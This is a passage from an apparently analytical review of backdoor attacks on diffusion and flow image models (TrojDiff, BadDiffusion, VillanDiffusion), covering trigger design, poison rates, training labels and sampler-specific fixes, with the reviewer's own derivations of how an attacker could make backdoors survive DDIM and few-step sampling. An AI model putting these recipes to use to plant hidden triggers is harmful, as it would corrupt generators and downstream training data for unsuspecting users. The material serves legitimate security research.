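- a class that is already in the training data, namely horses for CIFAR-10 and smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs
- a class from outside the training data, namely the handwritten digit 8 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits
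- one fixed image, a picture of Mickey Mouse

In the first case, the output looks like the model's normal output, and only its lack of variety reveals the attack. Chen and colleagues point out that people use generative models to make synthetic training data, and that a backdoored generator could harm the models they train on that data. A generator that suddenly produces only horses would be an example.

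The three attacks also differ in how much target data they use. For the in-domain attack, the training program uses each horse image in a batch twice, once in the ordinary process and once in the triggered one, with the same step t and noise ε. A tenth of CIFAR-10's images show horses, so there is about one triggered sample for every ten clean ones.

The other two attacks load a separate batch of target images at each step. Chen and colleagues describe this batch as "50% and 10% smaller" than the clean batch for the digit and the fixed image respectively. They probably mean half and a tenth of the clean batch, because they say a whole class is harder to learn than one image, yet the literal reading would give the single image more training data than the digit. In terms of BadDiffusion's poison rate, triggered samples would then make up about 9% of all samples for horses and for Mickey Mouse,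 and 33% for the digit.

*TrojFlow* (2024) covers similar attacks on flow models, a related family of image generators. It treats the two class attacks as much alike because both fit the backdoor to a distribution of images. It cites TrojDiff for the view that the choice of target distribution makes only a minor difference to how well and how efficiently the model learns it. TrojDiff's scores are consistent with this view but do not test it properly, because they come from unequal amounts of target data.

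### Results with DDPM

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned public DDPMs for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels. They trained for 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0002, then generated 10,000 images from triggered noise for each attack.

For the class attacks, TrojDiff measures the success rate with a classifier. It also measures attack precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space covered by real images of the target class. For comparison, it applies both measures to real test images of that class.

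| Target and measure | Images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the training data, success rate | Blended trigger | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| | Patch trigger | 79.3% | 92.4% |
| | Real test images | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Digit 8, success rate | Blended trigger | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| | Patch trigger | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| | Real test images | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Fixed image, MSE | Blended trigger | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
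| | Patch trigger | 0.000015 | 0.00027 |

The classifier's own accuracy matters most when interpreting the horse results. It recognises only 90.0% of real test horses, so the blended attack, with a success rate of 90.1%, may hardly fail at all. The patch attack's success rate is about eleven points lower. Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the patch may be harder for the network to track because it is confined to one corner, whereas blended noise carries a little of the trigger in every pixel.

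On CelebA, the triggered images scored higher than real ones in both success rate and attack precision (84.7% and 82.1% for the two triggers, against 71.9% for real images). Chen and colleagues conclude that the generated faces are closer to the training photographs than the test photographs are. The classifier is also rather imprecise here, with 80% accuracy over the eight classes. Neither measure penalises repetition, so a model that kept producing the same few faces could score just as well. Chen and colleagues measured recall, which reflects variety, for clean images but did not report it for triggered ones.

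For the digit, the success rate is a weak test because the classifier assigns every image to one of the ten digits. The attack precision is a better test, and it ranges from 71% to 76% for triggered images, slightly below the 77% for real test digits.

The errors for the fixed image are about as small as BadDiffusion's at poison rates of 20% and above, except for the patch trigger on CelebA, whose error of 0.00027 is still too small to see. The DDIM version of the attack, which has its own Trojan sampler, achieved similar results.

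### Training time

Chen and colleagues also tested the in-domain attack on CIFAR-10 after different amounts of training, using the blended trigger and the DDIM version of their sampler. The success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000, when the attack precision was 76.2%. The success rate levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

A model unaffected by the trigger would generate ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and about one in ten would be a horse. A rate of 0% means the half-trained model must have produced something other than ordinary images, probably images too distorted for the classifier to recognise. The Trojan sampler depends on the network predicting the noise at full strength. Until the network has learned to do this for triggered inputs, the sampler removes the wrong amount of noise.

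BadDiffusion trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, or about 19,500 steps. After that many steps, TrojDiff had not yet produced any horses. The comparison isn't quite fair, since BadDiffusion had to learn only one image, but it still makes Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can easily insert the backdoor seem overstated. They trained TrojDiff for 100,000 steps, an eighth of the 800,000 that Ho and colleagues used to train the original CIFAR-10 model.

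### How much randomness the trigger needs

With the blended trigger, the in-domain success rate on CIFAR-10 was highest at γ = 0.6. The rate fell to 83.4% at γ = 0.9, where the trigger makes up only a tenth of the mixture. At γ = 0.3, traces of the trigger remained visible in the generated images.

Chen and colleagues suggest that low γ leaves too little randomness for the model to learn from, and that at high γ the two kinds of noise overlap too much for the network to distinguish them. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the starting tensors hardly overlap even at γ = 0.9, where the mean of the squared entries is about 0.81, still far from 1 for a tensor with 3,072 entries. The difference is harder to detect later, when the emerging picture adds its own variation to the tensor, and the network may then fail to detect the trigger.

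*Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (Deng, Ye and Guo, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that the network treats the trigger as a cue. Deng and colleagues trained small diffusion models on noise from number generators with hidden regularities. The models learned these regularities, and in the examples shown they generated better images when the starting noise came from the same generator. Shuffling the numbers before training removed most of the effect. Deng and colleagues did not run TrojDiff itself, and they caution that TrojDiff's γ results do not establish that learning the trigger replaces learning the target data.

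Patch size matters little unless the patch is tiny. In a test with the DDIM version, a patch of size 1 did much worse than all the larger ones.

An attacker might expect a patch of pure white, with γ = 0 inside the square, to be the clearest trigger of all. In fact it spoils part of the image. Chen and colleagues compared the two settings on DDPMs:

| Target and measure | Dataset | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0 |
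|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the training data, attack precision | CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| | CelebA | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| Digit 8, attack precision | CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 40.1% |
| | CelebA | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Fixed image, MSE | CIFAR-10 | 0.000015 | 0.0024 |
| | CelebA | 0.00027 | 0.0022 |

With γ = 0, a grey square always appeared in the corner of the generated digits. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because the model cannot turn fixed pixels into varied outputs. But error also rose in the Mickey Mouse attack, which does not require varied outputs.

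A simpler explanation is that the sampler's formula multiplies the network's noise estimate by γ, so with γ = 0 the network has no influence on the pixels inside the square. The fresh noise there is also zero. Each of these pixels starts at 1, and the sampler subtracts the white trigger from it on a fixed schedule until it reaches (1 − s_T) / a_T, or about 0.003, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1. More training wouldn't help, because the result is the same whatever the network outputs.

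The size of the error fits this account. Suppose the patch is a tenth of the image's width and height, so it covers about 36 of the 4,096 pixels in a CelebA image, and the Mickey Mouse picture is plain white or black in that corner. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey patch is off by 0.5 at each pixel, and the MSE over the whole image is 0.25 × 36 / 4,096, or 0.0022, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. The account would also explain why attack precision fell most on the digits, since a grey square stands out on MNIST's black background but could easily blend into a photograph of a horse.

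At γ = 0.1, the network regains some control over the patch, and the attack works with just a tenth of the usual noise.

### TrojDiff and BadDiffusion compared

| | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|
| End of the second forward process | N(r, I), a poisoned photograph plus full noise | N(μ, γ²I), a blend of trigger and noise |
| Start of triggered generation | N(g, I) | N(μ, γ²I) |
| Weight of the trigger term at step t | 1 − a_t | s_t |
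| Training label | ε + c_t r | ε |
| Targets tested | One fixed image | One fixed image or a whole class |
| Sampler for triggered noise | The ordinary DDPM sampler | A Trojan sampler that uses μ and γ |

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff differ in their targets mostly in the experiments. Chou and colleagues define BadDiffusion's target y as a draw from a distribution, and their formulas would still hold if y were a different horse image each time, but they trained only with single images as targets.

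The two attacks differ more in their samplers. BadDiffusion works with the standard DDPM code, but anyone who runs TrojDiff's published sampler on triggered noise must already have the trigger and the value of γ.

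## Why a backdoor can work under DDPM sampling and fail under DDIM and ODE solvers

BadDiffusion's backdoor fails under ODE samplers because these samplers give the network's noise estimate half the weight that the ancestral sampler does, so the backdoor's correction term is half as large as it needs to be. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues traced the failure to this factor of two and built a version of the attack for ODE samplers.

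### BadDiffusion under faster samplers

Chou and colleagues had already reported the problem in an appendix to the BadDiffusion paper. They used CIFAR-10 models backdoored with a stop sign trigger at a 10% poison rate, and generated 10,000 triggered images with each of three faster samplers. DDIM ran for 50 steps, and DPM-Solver and its successor DPM-Solver++ ran for 20. The table compares these results with those for ancestral sampling and for a clean model.

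| Sampler | MSE, trigger's own pattern as target | MSE, corner pattern as target |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral, clean model | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| Ancestral | 0.0095 | 0.0042 |
| DDIM | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 0.131 | 0.113 |

With these samplers and the corner pattern, the backdoored model's images were slightly further from the target than a clean model's, so the paper's description of the attack as "less effective" is too mild.

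The backdoor's failure under DDIM and DPM-Solver can't be due to their dropping DDPM's Markovian assumption, that each step depends only on the one before. Chou and colleagues proposed that explanation, but they later made the attack work on the same samplers by changing only the training label. Their other suggestion, that a better correction term might help, turned out to be right.

### Where the factor of two comes from

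Each sampler step multiplies the network's noise estimate by a coefficient and subtracts the result. The coefficient is β_t / (s_t √α_t) in the ancestral step and about half that in a DDIM step of the same length with η = 0.

DDIM applies half the correction that the ancestral sampler applies at each step. This difference is harmless for ordinary noise, because the ancestral sampler adds fresh noise that makes up for the extra noise it removes, but the fresh noise contains no trigger. Both samplers have to remove the same amount of the poisoned image r at each step, so the correction has to be twice as large before DDIM halves it.

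The exact size follows from the DDIM rule. The calculation for a single step below is not taken from either paper, though VillanDiffusion reaches the same result for infinitely small steps. Suppose the tensor is on BadDiffusion's second forward process,

x' = a₁ y + (1 − a₁) r + s₁ ε

and the network outputs ε + c r. DDIM first estimates the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x' − s₁ (ε + c r)) / a₁ = y + ((1 − a₁ − c s₁) / a₁) r

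It then puts this estimate back at the next noise level, with weights a₂ and s₂:

x'_next = a₂ x̂_0 + s₂ (ε + c r)

The target y now has the weight a₂ and the noise has the weight s₂, as they should, whatever the value of c. To stay on the path, r must have the weight 1 − a₂:

a₂ (1 − a₁ − c s₁) / a₁ + c s₂ = 1 − a₂

Solving for c gives

c = (a₂ − a₁) / (a₂ s₁ − a₁ s₂)

Because a² + s² = 1, one can write a = cos φ and s = sin φ for some angle φ, which turns the formula into

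c = sin((φ₁ + φ₂) / 2) / cos((φ₁ − φ₂) / 2)

As the step gets smaller, φ₂ approaches φ₁ and c approaches sin φ₁, which is s_t. Ancestral sampling needs c = s_t / (1 + √α_t), or about s_t / 2.

The single pixel used earlier to check BadDiffusion's label shows the effect. It had a₁ = 0.5, s₁ ≈ 0.866, α_t = 0.99, r = 1, y = −0.5 and ε = 0.2, so its value was 0.4232. After one deterministic step, its value should be 0.4191. The table shows the value DDIM produces for each of three network outputs.

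| Network output | Correction c | Pixel after one DDIM step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0 | 0.4242 |
| BadDiffusion's label | 0.434 | 0.4216 |
| Exact DDIM correction | 0.865 | 0.4191 |

BadDiffusion's label makes up half of the gap between plain noise and the correct value.

The shortfall then compounds because each step also rescales what is left over from earlier steps. If the network always output BadDiffusion's label regardless of its input, the weight of r would be 1.49 instead of 0.99 after about 70 of 1,000 deterministic steps. This weight never exceeds 1 in training, so the network would receive an input unlike any it was trained on. These numbers are only illustrative, since a real network's output depends on its input, but the effect may explain why the attack fails almost completely instead of producing a slightly blurred target.

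### How VillanDiffusion sets the correction

VillanDiffusion makes the second forward process more general, so that it fits other noise schedules as well as DDPM's:

x'_t = α̂(t) y + ρ̂(t) r + β̂(t) ε

The functions α̂, ρ̂ and β̂ set the weights of the target, the poisoned image and the noise, respectively. Setting them to a_t, 1 − a_t and s_t gives BadDiffusion's path. In NCSN, a type of score-based model, α̂ stays constant and only the noise grows.

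Chou and colleagues write the reverse of this path as a stochastic differential equation with an extra term, H(t) r, that removes the trigger. They then convert it into a family of equations with the same marginals. A number ζ controls how much fresh noise each equation adds, with ζ = 1 for the SDE and ζ = 0 for the ODE. The conversion multiplies the score term by (1 + ζ) / 2 but leaves the trigger term as it is. The sampler also multiplies the network's output by (1 + ζ) / 2, so the trigger term inside that output must be divided by the same factor. The training label becomes

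ε − (2 / (1 + ζ)) · (H(t) / G²(t)) · r

where G²(t) is the factor by which the SDE multiplies the network's output.

On the DDPM schedule, H = −(1 − √α_t) / √α_t and G² = β_t / (s_t √α_t), so the ratio −H / G² is s_t / (1 + √α_t), which is BadDiffusion's c_t. The label therefore matches BadDiffusion's exactly when ζ = 1. Setting ζ = 0 doubles the correction to 2s_t / (1 + √α_t), which is within about half a percent of s_t. For the pixel above, the doubled correction is 0.868, while the exact DDIM value is 0.865.

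The published formula for one of the coefficients in H(t) has a misprint. It contains β̂(t − 1), while the derivation in the appendix has β̂²(t − 1). For the pixel above, an implementation that leaves out the square makes the correction 15% too large.

### VillanDiffusion on ODE samplers

Chou and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, with the stop sign as the trigger and ζ = 0 for VillanDiffusion. The targets were the hat and the trigger's own pattern, for which a clean model scores 0.241 and 0.148. These are the results at a 20% poison rate:

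| Sampler | Hat, BadDiffusion | Hat, VillanDiffusion | Own pattern, BadDiffusion | Own pattern, VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM (η = 0) | 0.236 | 0.00004 | 0.128 | 0.00067 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.235 | 0.00010 | 0.131 | 0.00028 |
| UniPC | 0.235 | 0.00010 | 0.131 | 0.00028 |
| PNDM | 0.236 | 0.00007 | 0.131 | 0.00048 |

PNDM is another fast deterministic sampler. BadDiffusion's SSIM for the hat was below 0.01 on all four samplers, while VillanDiffusion's was at least 0.996. Raising the poison rate to 50% hardly changed BadDiffusion's errors, which were still 0.234 or 0.235 for the hat. This would be expected if the label causes the failure, since more poisoned samples only train the network more thoroughly to make the same wrong correction.

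In a larger set of tests, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs at different poison rates. The results for two of the targets show how much poison the ODE version needs:

| Poison rate | Corner, UniPC | Corner, DDIM | Corner, PNDM | Shoe, UniPC | Shoe, DDIM | Shoe, PNDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.156 | 0.139 |
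| 10% | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 20% | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 0.000004 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |

The paper concludes that a rate of about 10% is sufficient, which is fair for most combinations. But at that rate, with DDIM and the corner pattern, about a quarter of the clean model's error remains and the SSIM is only 0.64. Every combination works at 20%.

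BadDiffusion reached an error of 0.004 for the corner pattern at 10%, with the same trigger, half as many epochs and ancestral sampling. The ODE version may be harder to learn because the correction is twice as large. But Chou and colleagues also trained the ODE version in half precision to save time, so the comparison does not show whether the larger correction is the cause.

The paper lists ten configurations of ODE samplers, but only about three are clearly separate tests, all of which support the theory. For the stop sign, the scores for UniPC, DEIS and the four versions of DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++ mostly match one another to the last printed digit. The scores for PNDM, LMSD and Heun's method also mostly match one another, while DDIM's scores differ from both groups. Different solvers should give at least slightly different images, so some entries may be the same computation under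 several names.

### Larger models and image repair

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a DDPM on CelebA-HQ portraits for 1,500 epochs and report a successful attack on ODE samplers at a 20% poison rate. They also attacked a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and report success with the stop sign and the hat at a 70% poison rate.

The attack on an NCSN was weaker. The researchers added training samples in which the bare trigger g replaced the poisoned photograph r, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger without a photograph. BadDiffusion had not needed this step. With added samples equal to 70% of the dataset's size, about 70% of triggered samples came close enough to the target to count as hits.

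The backdoor also works with fast samplers in image repair. Chou and colleagues repeated the repair experiment with damaged pictures, this time measuring the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target. They ran UniPC, DEIS, DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++ for 50 steps on 1,024 pictures, with the stop sign as the trigger and the shoe or the hat as the target. At a 20% poison rate, the MSE was below 0.005 for pictures with added noise or missing lines, compared with about 0.3 for a clean model. When a whole box was missing, the MSE rose to between 0.022 and 0.034, which was still about a tenth of the clean model's or less. The box may have removed some of the surroundings or part of the stop sign itself, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

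### Turning the randomness up and down

DDIM's η allows a more direct test. As η rises, each step removes more of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise in its place, so the correction needed should shrink. If one keeps the noise term in the single-step calculation above, the correction for small steps comes out as

c ≈ s_t / (1 + η²)

so η² plays the part of VillanDiffusion's ζ. BadDiffusion trains the network to use about 0.5 s_t, which should work at η = 1. VillanDiffusion's ODE version uses about s_t, which should work at η = 0.

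Chou and colleagues tried six values of η. These are their results for the stop sign and the hat at a 20% poison rate, next to the correction that the formula calls for:

| η | Correction needed | BadDiffusion, MSE | VillanDiffusion (ζ = 0), MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s_t | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 s_t | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 s_t | 0.237 | 0.0026 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 s_t | 0.239 | 0.087 |
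| 0.8 | 0.61 s_t | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 s_t | 0.019 | 0.146 |

Each attack works when its correction matches the sampler and fails at the opposite end of the range from stochastic to deterministic sampling. The same happens at a 50% poison rate and with the trigger's own pattern as the target.

The main text of the VillanDiffusion paper states the reverse, that BadDiffusion does badly at η = 1 and well at η = 0. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own theory, the numbers above and the appendix describing the experiment, where the conclusion is that BadDiffusion works only with SDE samplers.

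BadDiffusion's error rises as η falls, but nearly all of the rise happens between η = 1 and η = 0.8, where the error jumps from 0.019 to 0.240. The error barely changes below η = 0.8, although the appendix describes the change as gradual.

Too little correction also seems to harm the attack more than too much. At η = 0.8, BadDiffusion's correction is 18% too small and the attack fails completely. At η = 0.4, VillanDiffusion's correction is 16% too large and the attack still works. In the calculation above, too little correction makes the trigger grow beyond anything in the training data, while too much makes it fade early. The network may handle a trigger that is too faint better than one that is too strong.

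At η = 1, VillanDiffusion has an MSE of 0.146 but an SSIM of only 0.06. A mixture of perfect hats and ordinary pictures with the same MSE would have an SSIM of about 0.4, so few if any of the images can have been recognisable copies of the hat. The lower error probably reflects something simpler, such as similar overall brightness.

Even at η = 1, BadDiffusion has a larger error under DDIM than under the original ancestral sampler, where the error for this trigger and target was below 0.0005. The two samplers' update rules are identical at η = 1 if DDIM takes every step. But DDIM usually skips steps, and α_t in the formula s_t / (1 + √α_t) then has to cover the whole jump. This makes α_t smaller, so the correction needed is somewhat more than half of s_t. With 50 evenly spaced steps, for example, the correction starts at about 0.55 s_t. This could explain BadDiffusion's larger error.

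### Can one model serve both kinds of sampler?

The user picks the sampler, so a backdoor that worked with every sampler would be valuable to an attacker. VillanDiffusion is one recipe that covers both kinds of sampler, but the attacker has to choose ζ before training. In the paper's comparisons by sampler, the errors for ancestral sampling are as low as those for the ODE samplers. Chou and colleagues note that they took the ancestral results from the BadDiffusion paper, so these come from different models with a different label and don't show that one backdoor works with both kinds of sampler.

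The network has no input that indicates which sampler is running. On the second forward process, it would receive the same kind of tensor at the same step t from either sampler, yet it would have to output ε + (s_t / 2) r for the ancestral sampler and ε + s_t r for an ODE sampler. If the attacker trained on both labels equally, the squared-error loss would push the network towards their average, where the coefficient of r is about 0.75 s_t. This coefficient is too large for ancestral sampling and too small for an ODE sampler, and it would suit DDIM only at an η of about 0.58.

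Choosing a different path does not help. Suppose r has some other weight ρ_t instead of 1 − a_t. For small steps, the correction an ODE sampler needs is

c = (2s_t / β_t) · (½β_t ρ_t + dρ_t/dt)

and ancestral sampling needs exactly half of this. The two agree only if the correction is zero, which happens when ρ_t shrinks in proportion to a_t. The trigger then fades along with the target image, and by the last step almost none of it is left in the noise. A path that suits both kinds of sampler is therefore one without a usable trigger.

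An attacker could try to cover both kinds of sampler with two triggers, for example a stop sign whose label suits ancestral sampling and a grey box whose label suits ODE samplers. Whoever supplied the triggered noise would then need to know which sampler the application uses, or try both. If the attacker uses only one trigger, the ODE version is more useful because it works with the fast samplers. Someone using ancestral sampling would then avoid the backdoor without knowing it was there.

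### TrojDiff and DDIM

TrojDiff avoids the conflict by keeping the correction out of the network. Its training label is the same for DDPM and DDIM, so one set of weights can work with both if the attacker runs the matching Trojan sampler. Chen and colleagues report a success rate above 98% on both when the target is the digit 8.

After simplification, their Trojan DDIM step is

x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂_0 + s_{t−1} μ + √(s_{t−1}² − σ_t²) · γ ε_θ + γ σ_t z

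with x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t (γ ε_θ + μ)) / a_t. When σ_t = 0, this becomes

x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂_0 + s_{t−1} (γ ε_θ + μ)

This is the ordinary deterministic DDIM step with γ ε_θ + μ in place of ε_θ, so the special sampler only rescales the network's output and adds the trigger back.

The attacker could have the network do this itself by using γε + μ as the training label for triggered samples. If the network learned this label exactly, an ordinary DDIM step would recover the target image,

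x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t (γε + μ)) / a_t = x_0

and move to a_{t−1} x_0 + s_{t−1} (γε + μ), which is the next point on TrojDiff's path. The attack would then no longer need a changed sampler, at least with η = 0. This is a calculation and not an experiment, and a real network would only approximate the label.

The same label would fail under ordinary ancestral sampling. After one step, the trigger's weight would be √α_t · s_{t−1}² / s_t, which is less than the s_{t−1} the path requires. The sampler would also add fresh noise at full strength instead of scaling it by γ. Step by step, it would replace the trigger with ordinary noise.

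### Samplers with very few steps

With the label γε + μ, deterministic DDIM stays on TrojDiff's path at any step size because the trigger and the noise always have the same weight, s_t. VillanDiffusion's path gives them different weights. If its network outputs ε + s_t r, one DDIM step from angle φ₁ to φ₂ leaves the trigger r with weight cos(φ₁ − φ₂) − a₂ instead of 1 − a₂. With steps of equal angle, the difference per step is about 0.0005 for 50 steps, 0.012 for ten, and 0.076 for four. Since later steps magnify earlier errors, an attacker who expects users to take only a few steps would do better to weight the trigger by s_t or fit the correction to the number of steps.

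Flow-matching models, the family that TrojFlow attacks, are simpler in this respect. In a common version, the mixture is x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity ε − x_0. If the attacker replaces x_0 with the target y and ε with ε + g, the label becomes ε + g − y. A deterministic step of length h then gives

x_t − h (ε + g − y) = (1 − t + h) y + (t − h) (ε + g)

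which is again on the path, whatever the value of h. The label needs no separate correction term because the trigger is already part of the noise. As with DDIM, this holds only if the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way.

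## What the backdoor costs in clean image quality

A backdoored model has to generate good images from ordinary noise, or few people will use it. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, the three main attacks usually did little damage to image quality at the poison rates an attacker needs, but only TrojDiff measured the damage against a suitable baseline. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion often seem to improve the images, but most of that improvement probably comes from the extra training the attacker gives the model.

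### BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the public Google model they had started from, which has an FID of 14.83. These are the scores after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, for two triggers and two of the five targets:

| Poison rate | Grey box, corner | Grey box, hat | Stop sign, corner | Stop sign, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 14.83 | 14.83 | 14.83 |
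| 5% | 9.92 | 8.53 | 8.83 | 8.32 |
| 10% | 10.98 | 8.81 | 7.83 | 7.57 |
| 20% | 12.86 | 8.89 | 8.35 | 8.17 |
| 30% | 14.78 | 9.14 | 8.08 | 7.77 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 10.25 | 8.14 | 7.77 |
| 70% | 28.52 | 11.97 | 7.85 | 7.83 |
| 90% | 55.42 | 19.09 | 7.98 | 7.77 |

With the stop sign, the FID stays between 7.2 and 8.8 for all five targets at every poison rate. With the grey box, it rises as the poison rate increases, and for the corner pattern it exceeds the original model's score between poison rates of 30% and 50%.

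Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training collapse more easily and that the model overfits to the target at high poison rates. They add that colourful or complex targets protect against this. Their results are consistent with both suggestions. At 90% poisoning, the grey box trigger gives an FID of 42 to 55 with the three simplest targets, but 12 with the shoe and 19 with the hat.

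A shortage of clean photographs can't explain the damage. In BadDiffusion, each poisoned photograph replaces a clean one, so 90% poisoning leaves only 5,000 clean ones for training. The stop sign models had the same shortage and still scored 8.0 or better.

The network may instead be responding to some ordinary images as if they contained the trigger. A grey-box trigger shifts a whole area by the same amount, much as a plain wall or a patch of sky does in a photograph. If such an area appears partway through generation, the network could start to steer an ordinary image towards the target. Counting how many images generated from ordinary noise resemble the target could test this, but Chou and colleagues do not report such a count.

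Their experiment with trigger sizes gives this idea some support. Shrinking the trigger from 18 × 18 to 4 × 4 pixels raised the FID for eight of the ten trigger-target pairs, for example from 7.63 to 10.39 for the stop sign with the corner pattern. A smaller trigger is harder to tell apart from ordinary noise, so confusion should be more common. The two exceptions were the grey box with the shoe and with the hat, where the small trigger hardly produced a backdoor.

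### The effect of extra training

Below about 30% poisoning, every backdoored model in this experiment has a better FID than the original. These models also had 50 more epochs of training than the original, mostly on clean photographs, so their better scores don't show that backdoors improve image quality.

The extra training has a large effect, as the FIDs after every ten epochs show. These are for the grey box:

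| Epochs | Corner, 5% poison | Corner, 20% | Corner, 50% | Hat, 5% | Hat, 20% | Hat, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.45 | 20.58 | 40.44 | 16.85 | 18.10 | 18.93 |
| 20 | 14.22 | 19.38 | 22.31 | 14.94 | 16.11 | 21.74 |
| 30 | 14.90 | 21.43 | 21.76 | 12.27 | 15.09 | 15.45 |
| 40 | 12.80 | 14.96 | 21.80 | 10.99 | 11.95 | 13.43 |
| 50 | 9.99 | 13.44 | 20.61 | 8.65 | 9.14 | 10.82 |

All six models have worse image quality than the original after ten epochs, but five of the six are better than the original after 50. Whether the backdoor appears to harm or improve image quality therefore depends on how long the models are trained.

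The fair baseline is the same Google model fine-tuned for the same 50 epochs on clean data only. Chou and colleagues trained such a model but mention it only in a note, which contradicts itself. They give its FID as "about 28.59" and call this better than the original model's 14.83, although it is nearly twice as high and a lower FID is better. In the same note, they describe BadDiffusion's scores as still competitive with those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

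The 28.59 most likely has a stray digit and should read 8.59. That would indeed be better than 14.83, and "competitive" would fairly describe the backdoored models, which mostly score between 8 and 10. It would also be close to 8.66, the average FID of the ten models at 5% poisoning. If 28.59 is correct, clean training nearly doubled the FID and a small amount of poison prevented the damage, which is hard to believe. Still, 8.59 is a guess and shouldn't be treated as a measured baseline.

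A rough substitute is to compare the models at 5% and 20% poisoning, which had the same amount of training. For the grey box, the FID rises by 24% to 30% with the three simplest targets. For the other seven trigger-target pairs, it changes by about half a point or less in either direction. That is no more than the variation between repeats of the same experiment. For the grey box and corner pattern at 5%, Chou and colleagues report an FID of 9.92 in one place, 9.99 in another, and 9.33 in a third for what appears to be the same setting. At 20% poisoning, then, the backdoor noticeably reduces clean image quality for some trigger-target pairs but has no measurable effect for most.

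The same problem affects their other comparisons. With faster samplers, they tested models backdoored with the stop sign at a 10% poison rate:

| Sampler | Original model, FID | Backdoored models, FID |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 16.3 | 10.7 and 10.9 |
| DPM-Solver | 13.0 | 9.3 and 9.4 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 13.1 | 10.2 and 10.2 |

They interpret the lower scores as better utility, but here too only the backdoored models had the additional training.

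On CelebA-HQ, the original model had an FID of 8.43, and the backdoored ones had FIDs between 7.25 and 7.51. Chou and colleagues describe the result at 50% poisoning as a 10% improvement. The FID hardly changes between 20% and 50% poisoning, which suggests that the poison itself has little effect on it.

The gain here is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, possibly because the original model was better. The "ema" in the name of Google's CelebA-HQ model stands for exponential moving average, meaning that its weights are averaged over many training steps, a standard way to improve image quality. The CIFAR-10 model's name has no such label, so that model may have had more room to improve.

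Training from scratch produced worse images than fine-tuning:

| Poison rate | Corner, fine-tuned | Corner, from scratch | Hat, fine-tuned | Hat, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.92 | 18.06 | 8.53 | 18.01 |
| 20% | 12.86 | 21.97 | 8.89 | 19.53 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 31.66 | 10.25 | 24.63 |

Even at 5% poisoning, the models trained from scratch scored worse than Google's original. Shorter training may be the reason, since their 400 epochs amount to about 156,000 training steps, a fifth of what Ho and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 model. Chou and colleagues report no clean model trained from scratch in the same way, so the effect of the backdoor is unknown. Scores worsened as poisoning increased from 5% to 50%, which is some evidence that the backdoor reduces image quality, but the more heavily poisoned models were also trained on fewer clean photographs.

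### TrojDiff's matched baseline

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning a clean model on the ordinary training data, at the same learning rate as the backdoored models. They generated 50,000 images per model and also measured precision and recall. Precision is calculated like attack precision, but for ordinary images and the whole training set, and reflects how realistic the images are. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region covered by generated ones, and reflects how varied the generated images are. Higher scores are better for both measures.

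The last column gives the lowest and highest values among six backdoored models, one for each combination of two triggers and three kinds of target.

| Sampler and dataset | Measure | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | FID | 3.18 | 4.60 | 4.59 to 4.81 |
| | Precision | 81.2% | 81.3% | 80.6% to 82.4% |
| | Recall | 63.4% | 61.4% | 59.3% to 61.7% |
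| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | FID | 4.21 | 4.25 | 4.28 to 4.98 |
| | Precision | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.9% to 82.6% |
| | Recall | 61.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% to 61.1% |
| DDPM, CelebA | FID | 5.89 | 5.88 | 5.43 to 5.98 |
| | Precision | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% to 82.9% |
| | Recall | 50.9% | 52.2% | 51.7% to 52.8% |
| DDIM, CelebA | FID | 6.27 | 6.29 | 5.40 to 6.87 |
| | Precision | 80.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% to 82.5% |
| | Recall | 49.7% | 50.0% | 48.5% to 51.5% |

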